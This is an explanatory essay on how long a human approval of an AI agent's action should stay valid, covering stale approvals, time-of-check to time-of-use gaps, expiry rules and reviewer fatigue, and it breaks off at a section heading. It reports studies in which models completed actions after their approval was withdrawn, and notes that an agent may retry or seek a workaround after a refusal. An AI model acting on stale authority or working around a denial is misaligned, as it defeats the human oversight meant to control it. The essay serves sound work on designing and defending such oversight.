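# How long a human approval of an AI agent's action should stay valid

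## What an approval window is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns its replies into actions, such as sending email, editing files or moving money. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness determines which actions the model may take without asking and which need a person's consent. When consent is needed, the harness shows a request and waits. If the person approves, the agent may act within a second or much later, after other steps, a queue or an overnight pause. The approval window is the time during which the approval can still authorise the action.

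### An invoice at 10:00 and at 10:45

Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 for permission to pay a vendor's invoice. A manager checks the amount and the vendor, finds nothing wrong, and approves at 10:05. The agent has other work to finish first. The company's compliance team blocks the vendor at 10:30, and the agent pays the invoice at 10:45.

The case is a version of invoice 4711, the running example in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's version has no clock times, and its approver may be software, but the problem is the same. The agent, invoice and amount have not changed since the approval, but the vendor's standing has, and that alone removes the authority to pay.

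The approval is the manager's recorded yes at 10:05. Dispatch is when the agent's instruction goes to the system that carries it out, at 10:45. Drift is a change, after approval, in the facts, the rules or the approver's authority on which the approval was based. An approval is stale if it was right when the manager gave it but would be wrong at dispatch because of drift.

Drift can occur without any change to the vendor. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) includes changes in policy and authority as well as changes in the facts and evidence of a case. By 10:30, the company might have lowered the sum above which a payment needs two signatures, or moved the manager to a job without the power to approve payments. Either change could make the 10:05 approval stale even if the invoice stayed the same. Some drift is harmless. If the company's bank balance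 falls from £90,000 to £80,000, the approval of a £1,200 invoice is still right, even though a fact behind it has changed.

It helps to keep stale approvals apart from approvals that were wrong all along. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, do this with a simple test. Write g(a, x) = 1 if action a is acceptable in circumstances x, and 0 if it is not. An approval has gone stale when

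g(a, x at the check) = 1 and g(a, x at use) = 0.

If the first value is already 0, the approver made a mistake, and time had nothing to do with it. Their approver is an automated guardrail on a self-adjusting computer system, but they argue that the hazard extends to any delayed approver whose verdict depends on conditions that keep moving, and a manager with an invoice fits that description. The distinction matters for the window because expiry addresses only one of the two errors directly. A manager who misread the invoice at 10:05 has approved a bad payment whether it goes out at 10:06 or at 10:45. (A refusal can also go out of date, when an action that was wrong at the check becomes acceptable later. Shraga and colleagues class that as a missed opportunity, not as a danger.)

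Computer security already has a name for this interval, the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because a condition can change after a system checks it and before the system acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models, which read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed in between. An attacker can exploit that assumption, but an ordinary process that knows nothing about the agent can also make it false. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives examples from cloud computing, where a system certifies an action but executes it only after another process has changed the firewall rules, replaced the access keys or shut down the target machine. The invoice case didn't involve an attacker either, since the compliance team was doing its job.

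The gap also opens before the approval. Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from when the system collected the facts, rather than from the verdict. If the agent looked up the vendor at 9:55 and put the result into its 10:00 request, the information is 50 minutes old when the payment leaves, but the approval is only 40 minutes old, so a window that starts when the human clicks "approve" leaves out the first ten minutes.

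How much harm the 50 minutes can do depends on the facts behind the approval. According to Shraga and colleagues, the delay determines how long the approval is exposed, and the behaviour of the surrounding system determines whether it becomes invalid in that time. A vendor's registered address might stay correct for years, while a share price may be out of date within a second.

An ordinary access check at 10:45 might not have stopped the payment, because the agent still held valid credentials for the payment system and the log still showed an approval. Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to proceed. Software that treated the manager's recorded approval as current permission would have paid the blocked vendor.

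### Three clocks

A policy such as "approvals expire after 30 minutes" can refer to three different things, and they fail in different ways.

The request timeout is how long an unanswered request waits before it lapses. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, treats a timeout as a separate outcome from approval and rejection, and lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or puts it on hold. Joshi notes that a harness that denies requests after a timeout keeps work from stalling but makes the decision for the person. If the harness waits without limit, the decision stays with the person, but the agent may sit idle all night. Waiting and sending one reminder is a compromise, but the agent can still stall. Joshi's rule is that a running harness should never answer a request automatically, though the catalogue it comes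 from draws heavily on one desktop harness.

Designers who use a timeout have to be careful how they report it to the agent, since it means that nobody responded, not that someone refused. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" can lead a model to retry or look for a workaround, and recommends a message that names the source of the refusal and makes clear that the action did not happen.

A shorter request timeout limits how old the facts can get before someone approves the action, but it also means that more requests lapse while people are in meetings. It doesn't change how long an approval stays valid once given. The two periods add up, so with a 30-minute request timeout and a 15-minute approval window, an agent can act on facts that were current when it asked but are 45 minutes old when it acts.

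A single-use approval authorises one action once. Its window opens when the human approves the action and closes when the action is dispatched or the approval expires, whichever comes first. Software must enforce the single use carefully, because programs crash and retry. In the design of Zhang and colleagues, the runtime checks that the approval is current and unexpired, marks it as spent, and only then lets the action begin. A retry, or a second process holding the same approval, therefore can't use it again. If the program crashes just after marking the approval, the approval stays spent. The manager may then have to approve a new request, but the crash can't leave behind an approval that authorises a second payment.

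A standing grant authorises repeated actions of the same kind, for a session, for a fixed period or indefinitely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes agent systems that borrow the "Always", "Once" or "Never" menu from mobile phones. "Once" gives a single-use approval, and "Always" creates a standing grant with no end date. Grants also differ in how much they cover. Joshi distinguishes a grant for one exact command from a grant for every command that starts the same way, and both from a grant for a whole tool, which covers anything the tool can do. Storage matters too, because a restart erases a grant that the harness holds only in session memory but not one saved to a file.

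Drift does more damage under a standing grant. An approval for invoice 4711 alone lets the agent make only one payment to the blocked vendor. But if the manager told the agent to pay this vendor's invoices as they arrive, every payment after 10:30 is wrong, and the payments continue until the grant expires or someone withdraws it.

Shortening the window also affects the number of approval requests differently in the two cases. A single-use approval needs a new request only if dispatch comes after expiry, which happens for about N × P(D > W) out of N approvals, where D is the delay between approval and dispatch and W is the window. A standing grant needs renewal at every expiry while the work continues. Over H hours, a grant that lasts L hours produces about H/L requests, including the original, so halving L doubles the number of requests.

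In a hypothetical eight-hour day, an agent makes 20 payments. Fifteen go out within a minute of approval, four after 20 minutes and one after 45. We assume that if the agent has to request approval again, it pays as soon as the request is approved.

| Window | Requests with single-use approvals | Requests with a standing grant, renewed at every expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 16 |
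| 15 minutes | 25 | 32 |
| 2 minutes | 25 | 240 |

The single-use figures barely change as the window shortens, and they stay the same below 15 minutes because every payment that would be late is already late by then. The standing grant starts out less demanding but ends up needing an absurd 240 requests. A sensible harness would avoid this by renewing the grant only when the agent next needs it, which caps the requests at one per payment. But the manager would then be approving payments nearly one at a time, which the standing grant was meant to prevent.

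A short window adds little burden for single-use approvals that the agent acts on promptly, but much more for long jobs, queued work and anything that runs on a standing grant.

### The dilemma

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call the general problem authorization decay, meaning that authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds. For example, the user may change the instructions, or the task may finish while the credential remains valid. They list several defences, including time limits, caps on the number of uses, checkpoints where the agent must ask again, and revocation triggered by events. They write that all of these need calibrating, because asking for reauthorisation too often "breeds fatigue" and leads to broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely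 leaves stale authority in force.

This argument comes from a narrative review, and the passage offers no measurement of either side. A remembered approval is a standing grant of permission. If a company cuts its window to five minutes and a manager, tired of being asked, clicks "always", the approval no longer expires. The stricter rule can then leave more stale authority in force than a looser one would have. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the related point that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

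How long an approval lasts is a separate setting from which actions need one, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) observes that too many approval prompts lead people to click by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. That dilemma is about which actions need approval. A company could require approval for very few actions and still let each approval expire within minutes.

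Surapani and colleagues also object that expiry depends on clock time and not on the state of the task. They point out that a call that was valid as the first step of a job may be invalid as the fiftieth, and that a credential can expire halfway through work that is still proper. The invoice example shows both faults. With a 30-minute window, the approval expires at 10:35, so the agent has to ask again at 10:45. That is the right result here, but the agent would also have to ask again on days when nobody had blocked anything. And if the agent had paid at 10:34, four minutes after the block, the payment would have gone through because the approval was still within its window.

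The other half of the dilemma concerns the reviewer. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links it to decision fatigue. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, so it depends on how similar the requests look as well as how many there are. Rubber-stamping is approving requests without examining them. The catch rate is the share of harmful or stale requests that a reviewer refuses.

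Of these, the catch rate matters most for the window, and it cannot be measured from approval logs alone. A manager who approves 99 requests in 100 may be rubber-stamping them, or may be reading carefully and finding that 99 are fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust in the agent. To find out whether a reviewer catches bad requests, someone has to send the reviewer requests that are known to be bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, in which reviewers receive proposals that are harmless but materially wrong, and the system blocks the test action before it can have any effect. It also points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than it is under the company's stated policy.

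A repeat request at 10:45 therefore protects the company only if the manager notices that the vendor is now blocked. That depends partly on the manager and partly on the harness. The harness may show the vendor's current status, or it may only repeat the 10:00 request word for word, which the manager remembers approving.

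## How quickly an approval goes out of date

In the invoice example, the compliance team blocked the vendor 25 minutes after the manager's approval. It could just as easily have done so after 25 seconds, or not at all, and the manager couldn't have predicted which from the invoice. To decide how long approvals should stay valid, a company needs some idea of how fast the facts behind them change. Some kinds of facts change much faster than others.

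### What can change

The target of an action can change between approval and execution. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coding agent that had two sessions working on the same file. Session A's request to write to the file joined a queue. Meanwhile, session B obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When session A's turn came, nobody had revoked its approval, and the software confirmed who was asking, the file's location, the operation and the version of the permissions. It did not compare versions of the file, so session A's old text replaced session B's new text. This was a single live run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

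A price can also change before the agent acts. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test page where an agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent reads the page and $700 by the time it clicks, and the page otherwise looks the same.

An approval can go out of date even when the action and its target stay the same, because the circumstances can change. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily limit. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Either transfer alone would stay within the limit, but together they would bring the total to 11. Someone who rechecked only the account named in one request would miss the problem, because the other transfer uses a different account. If a person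 has to review one of the transfers, the other has more time to go through before the review is finished.

The approver can also withdraw the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release under a single approval, which the approver then revokes. The package, destination and specification do not change, so a check that the files are current passes and the release goes out without a valid approval.

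Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws that vendors have fixed) for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, the product still accepted an approval after something it depended on had changed. For example, someone had rewritten the approved script, or had tightened the policy while the action was in a queue. In the other 12, the product ran something that the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the request hadn't displayed. No approval window is short enough to prevent that. Advisories cover only the flaws that somebody found and reported, so five in 17 is not an estimate of how often approvals go out of date.

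The user may also want something different by the time the agent acts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) notes that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Often there is no record that the user has changed their mind, so software can't check for this the way it can check a vendor's status before paying. A time limit is crude, but it makes the agent ask again.

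Santos-Grueiro found that agents mostly don't notice drift themselves. Five language models worked through 18 tasks under a system prompt that permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered a condition. When given no signal of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a plain notice, those counts fell to one and zero. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, went ahead in 15 and 10 runs even with the notice.

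In many of the silent runs, the models had no way to find out that the approval had changed. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through tools the agents already had, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine. A dedicated tool for checking the approval's status helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell to two. Sonnet used it after the change in only 12 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only to 22.

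### Why age is only a proxy

An age limit helps if older approvals are more often wrong. Some of the best evidence on this comes from human software developers. In *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) studied the shared code behind Uber's Android and iOS apps. Reviewers there approve a change before the developer submits it, and by then other people may have altered the code that the change relies on. Over a year of data, the chance that a change would break the shared code rose with its age at submission, measured relative to the latest version of the code. For changes between one and ten hours old, the chance was already between 10% and 20%.

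They also found, in nine months of data, that the chance of a real conflict was 5% when two changes were in progress at once in the same parts of the code, and 40% when there were 16. This suggests that an approval's age matters because it gives other people time to act. An approval might be safe to use for a week if nobody else is editing the file, but an hour could be too long if 15 other people are.

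Uber's figures apply only loosely to agents. A broken build is easier to detect than a payment that has become wrong, and Uber measured the age of the code rather than the age of the approval. But a company could count similar events for its agents, such as how often someone changes a vendor's record or spends from the same budget when the agent makes payments.

### Replaying old approvals against new states

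The most direct measurement of how fast approvals expire comes from Shraga and colleagues, who used simulations. Their five simulated systems all adjust themselves as they run:

- DeltaIoT, a wireless network of small devices
- SimTune, which tunes a simulator of cloud workloads
- mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults
- SWITCH, an object-detection service that changes models as its load changes
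- SimDex, which assigns jobs to workers

In each system, a controller proposes actions, and a fixed rule determines whether an action is acceptable. In DeltaIoT, for instance, packet loss (the share of messages lost) must not exceed 10%.

The researchers applied the rule to each proposed action using the system's state at the time, then applied it again to the same action using the states recorded 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps later. They counted a verdict as changed if the later answer differed from the first. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of actions in SimDex and 48.4% in DeltaIoT, with the other three systems in between.

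The shape of the curve matters more than its height when choosing a window. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, the share of verdicts that changed was already near 48% after one step and barely moved after that, so cutting a window from eight steps to one would gain almost nothing. In mRUBiS, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so the same cut would roughly halve the number of changed verdicts, though about one in six would still change. SWITCH's curve was roughly flat and SimDex's was low throughout, so a shorter window would achieve little in either.

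Some arithmetic helps explain why a curve might level off near 48%. Suppose an action is acceptable in a share p of all states, and each state is unrelated to the one before it. The verdict then changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 0.6 and never exceeds 50%. So a rate near 48% after one step is about what we would expect if the earlier check carried almost no information about the later state. Shraga and colleagues say that such weak persistence fits their data, but that the curves alone don't establish the cause.

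The 48% also overstates the danger, because it includes refused actions that became acceptable later. A narrower measure is the share of approvals, among those that were right when checked, that were wrong eight steps later. Without an expiry rule, that share ranged from 3.4% to 24.7%. The table gives both measures, along with results for the researchers' own expiry rule. The two measures come from different sets of actions, so they are not directly comparable.

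| Simulated system | Verdicts that changed, by delay | Approvals wrong after eight steps, no expiry | Approvals wrong after eight steps, with the expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | near 48% from the first step | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | near 48% from the first step | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | 16.5% at one step, 32.7% at eight | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | roughly flat | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | low throughout, 5.3% at eight | 3.4% | 0.6% |

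A step here is one cycle of the system's control loop, and its length varies by system. If the loop runs every quarter of a second, a two-second delay is eight steps. These percentages can't be converted into a figure for an invoice that has waited 45 minutes.

### An expiry time that follows the risk

The expiry rule gives each approval its own lifetime, which Shraga and colleagues call a validity horizon. This lifetime is meant to be longer when the system is far from its safety limit and conditions have been calm.

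If the measured quantity z has to stay at or below a limit θ, the margin is m = θ − z. If z can never move by more than b in one step, it moves by at most K × b in K steps, so the approval is still good as long as K × b ≤ m. The approval therefore lasts for at least m / b steps.

Nobody knows b in advance, so the rule replaces it with the recent volatility v, a running average of how far z has been moving per step:

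v now = 0.1 × (size of the latest move) + 0.9 × (v one step earlier)

Under this average, a past movement loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps. The horizon is then

horizon = min(cap, max(m, 0) / max(v, floor)).

The max(m, 0) sets the horizon to zero for any quantity already past its limit. The floor on volatility is for a quantity that has briefly stopped moving, since dividing by a volatility of zero would make the approval last forever. The cap sets the longest an approval can last, however low the volatility is.

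Suppose packet loss in a network is 6% and the limit is 10%, so the margin is 0.04. If packet loss has been moving by about 0.005 per step, the horizon is 0.04 / 0.005 = 8 steps. If the volatility doubles to 0.01, the horizon falls to 4. An action that will reach the network in eight steps can go ahead in the calm case, but in the rougher one the system has to use a fallback, such as repeating the last safe setting. Now suppose that packet loss has hardly moved for a long time. With a floor of 0.001 the formula gives 40 steps, and a cap of 20 would cut that to 20. (The floor and cap here are invented for illustration.)

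At a delay of eight steps, the horizon rule reduced the share of approvals that had gone wrong from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. A rule that refused every action would score 0%, so it also matters how many good actions the rule blocks. The researchers tested this only in DeltaIoT, where the average reward was −960 both with the horizon rule and with no expiry rule (closer to zero is better). A variant that used the margin and ignored volatility also reduced the share of approvals that had gone wrong to 0%, but the reward fell to −1050. A variant that used only volatility kept the reward at −965 but let 23.9% of approvals go wrong, almost as many as with no rule.

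The test also included a fixed deadline, which is what most people mean by an approval window. It did worst, with a reward of −1200. However, every approval in the test was eight steps old when used, so a fixed deadline could only allow all of them or block all of them, and the low reward suggests that it blocked them. In an office, where some approvals are seconds old and others are hours old, a deadline would at least separate the fresh ones from the rest. The result suggests that deadlines can perform badly, but it doesn't show how badly they would perform with mixed delays.

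The horizon rule has a more basic weakness, which its designers acknowledge. It predicts future change from recent volatility, so it misses sudden jumps. If a link fails and packet loss jumps from 6% to 12% in one step, an approval with a horizon of eight steps is wrong for the next seven. The rule can also be too strict, because it assumes that every change is toward the limit. If packet loss rises or falls at random by 0.5 percentage points at each step, the changes partly cancel, and it typically takes about 64 steps, not eight, to move 4 percentage points.

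The formula also needs a number with a limit. The team budget described by Peng and Wu has one, and the formula is suitably cautious there. With 9 credits spent and a 1-credit transfer to approve, the margin under the 10-credit limit is zero, so the approval gets no lifetime. The formula is harder to apply to the invoice, because a vendor is either blocked or not, and a vendor that compliance will block in ten minutes may look exactly like one that it will never block. Rechecking the record at dispatch is the more natural defence for facts like that.

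The measurements also have limits. The replay compares an action with a later state from the original recording and doesn't simulate how the system would have behaved if the action had really been late. No human approvers took part. In the main experiment, a fixed rule approved the actions, so its approvals were correct by definition when it made the check. In a separate test in DeltaIoT, four language models approved actions, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later. Those figures include both approvals that went stale and approvals that were wrong from the start.

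### Gaps of a few seconds

Little research covers this problem in language-model agents. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers for its time-of-check to time-of-use category: *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

*Mind the Gap* introduces a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench, built from an existing set of 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark excludes tasks that test for malicious instructions. It also excludes tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs a check and a later use. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, the correct sequence of calls reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed. The information could change in between, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it does.

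They then tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced vulnerable plans from 55 out of 66 to 53. An automated monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. The third defence combined a check and the action that followed it into a single tool. With all three in place, the average gap between the check and the action fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. It isn't clear how that 12% fits with the 55 vulnerable plans. If there was one run per task, the improvement amounts to about three runs.

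Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a web page changes during the 5 to 15 seconds a browser agent typically takes to work out its next click. They ran ten open-source agents on nine test pages that changed during that time and on five real websites. All ten acted on out-of-date prices or stock levels, and all ten had login codes or puzzles expire before they could submit them. Three coped with layout changes because they select a named element on the page, while the others click on a position on the screen. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference to the one agent the researchers tried it on.

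These gaps last seconds and don't include any wait for a person. If a price can change in the 10 seconds a model takes to choose a click, it can also change while a request waits for a manager to finish a meeting. But the experimenters triggered the changes deliberately, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate the risk over longer waits.

### How long approved actions wait

To estimate how many approvals go stale, a company would need to know how long its agents wait between approval and dispatch. There seem to be no published field data on this for AI agents. The nearest equivalent again comes from code review, where a reviewer's acceptance corresponds to the approval and merging the change into the shared code corresponds to dispatch. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed 569,914 reviews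 from two platforms, Gerrit and Phabricator.

On Phabricator, reducing the wait after acceptance could speed up reviews by an estimated 29% to 63%, so a good part of the process happened after a human had approved the change. Phabricator requires someone to merge an accepted change by hand, whereas Gerrit by default starts merging as soon as a change meets the acceptance rules. An agent that acts as soon as it gets permission is more like Gerrit, while one whose approved actions wait for a nightly batch, or for another person to press a button, is more like Phabricator.

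Companies can measure these delays by logging when the agent collected the facts, when the human approved, and when the action went out. Shraga and colleagues recommend tracking the whole distribution of delays, since the median can hide the ones that matter. In the hypothetical day of 20 payments, 15 went out within a minute of approval, so the median delay was under a minute. But the five late payments waited a total of 125 minutes, at least 89% of the time in which approved payments could have gone stale.

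## What repeated requests do to the reviewer

A shorter approval window protects the company only to the extent that the reviewer catches bad requests, and the extra requests it creates might lower the share the reviewer catches.

People usually call such a decline approval fatigue, but the term doesn't identify its cause. At least three things can make a reviewer approve requests quickly, and each has a different remedy.

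### Three reasons for a quick yes

One effect is habituation. A manager who has seen the same approval box many times stops paying attention to it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) reported an online experiment that tracked people's mouse movements. Once participants had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security, they paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how much the warning looked like the notification, and the researchers concluded that fatigue wasn't the cause. If approval requests work the same way, a manager could already be habituated when the first request of the day arrives, because so much other software uses similar boxes. A repeat request that looks exactly like the original would be especially easy to overlook.

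A tired reviewer, by contrast, has less attention for everything, including requests that look new. Hospitals have had both problems with software that warns doctors about drugs. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) wrote that "alert fatigue" was poorly defined and split it into two possible mechanisms. These were overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A break might help a reviewer who is overloaded, and making requests look different might help one who is desensitised.

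Approving a request quickly can also be sensible. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful action takes an hour to put right. Reading every request then takes 20 seconds per request and saves at most 3.6 seconds on average, so a manager who skims is using the time well. If a harmful action took eight hours to put right, reading would save up to 28.8 seconds per request, and skimming would be a mistake. Neither rest nor a new design would much change the behaviour of a manager who skims because reading takes longer than it saves, but evidence that a particular request is riskier than usual should change it.

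Software practitioners seem to adjust their scrutiny in roughly this way. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, their scrutiny varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, as well as time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved their checks later instead of giving them up.

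However, a reviewer may keep expecting requests to be safe after the reasons for expecting it no longer hold. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A manager who was right to trust an agent's first 500 requests may trust later ones just as much after the agent gets access to a new payment system.

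### Why a high approval rate doesn't settle it

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to carry out a single action. It accepts that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

You can't tell that from approval logs, especially when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful and that a reviewer approves all the harmless ones. The approval rate is 99.9% if the reviewer catches all 10 and 100% if the reviewer catches none. Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, and those refusals could easily outnumber refusals of harmful requests. The 3% of requests that users reject could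 all be harmless. Many users have also set broad rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and the 3% doesn't include those commands.

Anthropic compares the 3% with a 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval, so users of the same product don't approve everything. They may reject more plans because a plan looks different from the usual prompt and they aren't habituated to it. It could also be that a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Tiredness explains the difference less well, since a tired user would probably approve plans too, unless plans tend to come early in a session. The comparison would be more useful if someone knew how many of the plans and prompts deserved rejection.

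### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's post also describes an experiment that avoids this problem, because the experimenters knew which request was bad. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

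Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated classifier that it was introducing to replace most prompts. The classifier, which allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

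| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the classifier. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and with the testers it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

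With this many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't account for a figure as low as 13.6%. The doubts concern who the testers were, what they had at stake and how the company ran the comparison.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval couldn't damage their own projects. They had less reason to read carefully than someone at work would, so the catch rate in ordinary use may be higher. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, which would raise the rate measured in the study. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The low stakes wouldn't have affected the classifier, so the study may exaggerate its advantage over people. Even so, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

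Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The post announces that the classifier will become the default for most individual and team plans, so a low score for human reviewers helped the company's case. The counts may still be accurate, and the vendor recorded the testers' decisions. The company's interest is a better reason for caution about what the post omits, such as how many different commands the study used and how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The second figure matters because any classifier can catch more harmful actions by blocking more harmless ones. In a commentary that shares the post's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wants independent confirmation of the company's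 separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

The most interesting result for the approval window is Anthropic's conclusion that people did worse as sessions got longer. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts.

That may be true, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. It is unclear from the published account whether the experimenters randomised the length of the sessions or the position of the command. If they didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands, hasty ones catch 5%, and neither rate changes during the session. If 80% of the early group are careful and everyone in the late group is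 hasty, the early group catches 17% and the late group 5%. That would produce the whole decline without anyone becoming less attentive.

The post doesn't say how many testers were in each group either. If only 60 saw the command after 50 prompts, for example, a 5% catch rate would mean three refusals, and one or two more would raise the rate to about 7% or 8%.

Even with proper randomisation, the cause of a decline would be unclear. After 50 safe prompts in a row, a tester might be habituated or tired, or might have reasonably concluded that the prompts in this study were safe.

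### Misses that repetition doesn't explain

If we take the 17% and the 5% at face value, 83% of the dangerous commands got past testers who were still early in their sessions. The fall over the rest of the session was 12 percentage points. A company that lengthened its window to spare reviewers would, on these figures, raise their catch rate from very poor to poor. (Professional testers may have been habituated to such prompts long before the study began, so the 17% isn't the catch rate of someone who is new to them.)

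People also miss problems when they are trying to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. A manager could likewise study the 10:45 request for a minute, confirm the amount and invoice number again, and never check the vendor's standing.

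The information a request displays makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start, often in a way visible only from earlier steps. For example, an agent might fill an innocently named file with data the user had said not to share, then ask to send it to an approved auditor. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

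| What the request showed | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

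Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, may have helped too, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included no effect. The better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the shortest ones. If a company shortens its window and keeps the bare request, it interrupts the manager more often without telling them what has changed.

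The volunteers with the bare request still caught 45% of the unsafe actions, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. This was despite the bare request often not showing what was wrong, whereas the commands Anthropic's testers saw were clearly dangerous. One likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad prompt per session. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises human-factors research that found people detected fewer signals as the signals became rarer and the watch went on longer. But the volunteers were only reviewing, while the testers were also doing a coding task, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone.

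Stale requests will also usually be rare. In the hypothetical day of 20 payments, a two-minute window adds five repeat requests, and on most days all five will still be fine. The manager learns to expect that nothing has changed when a request is repeated, which is usually correct but makes the manager less likely to notice the blocked vendor.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

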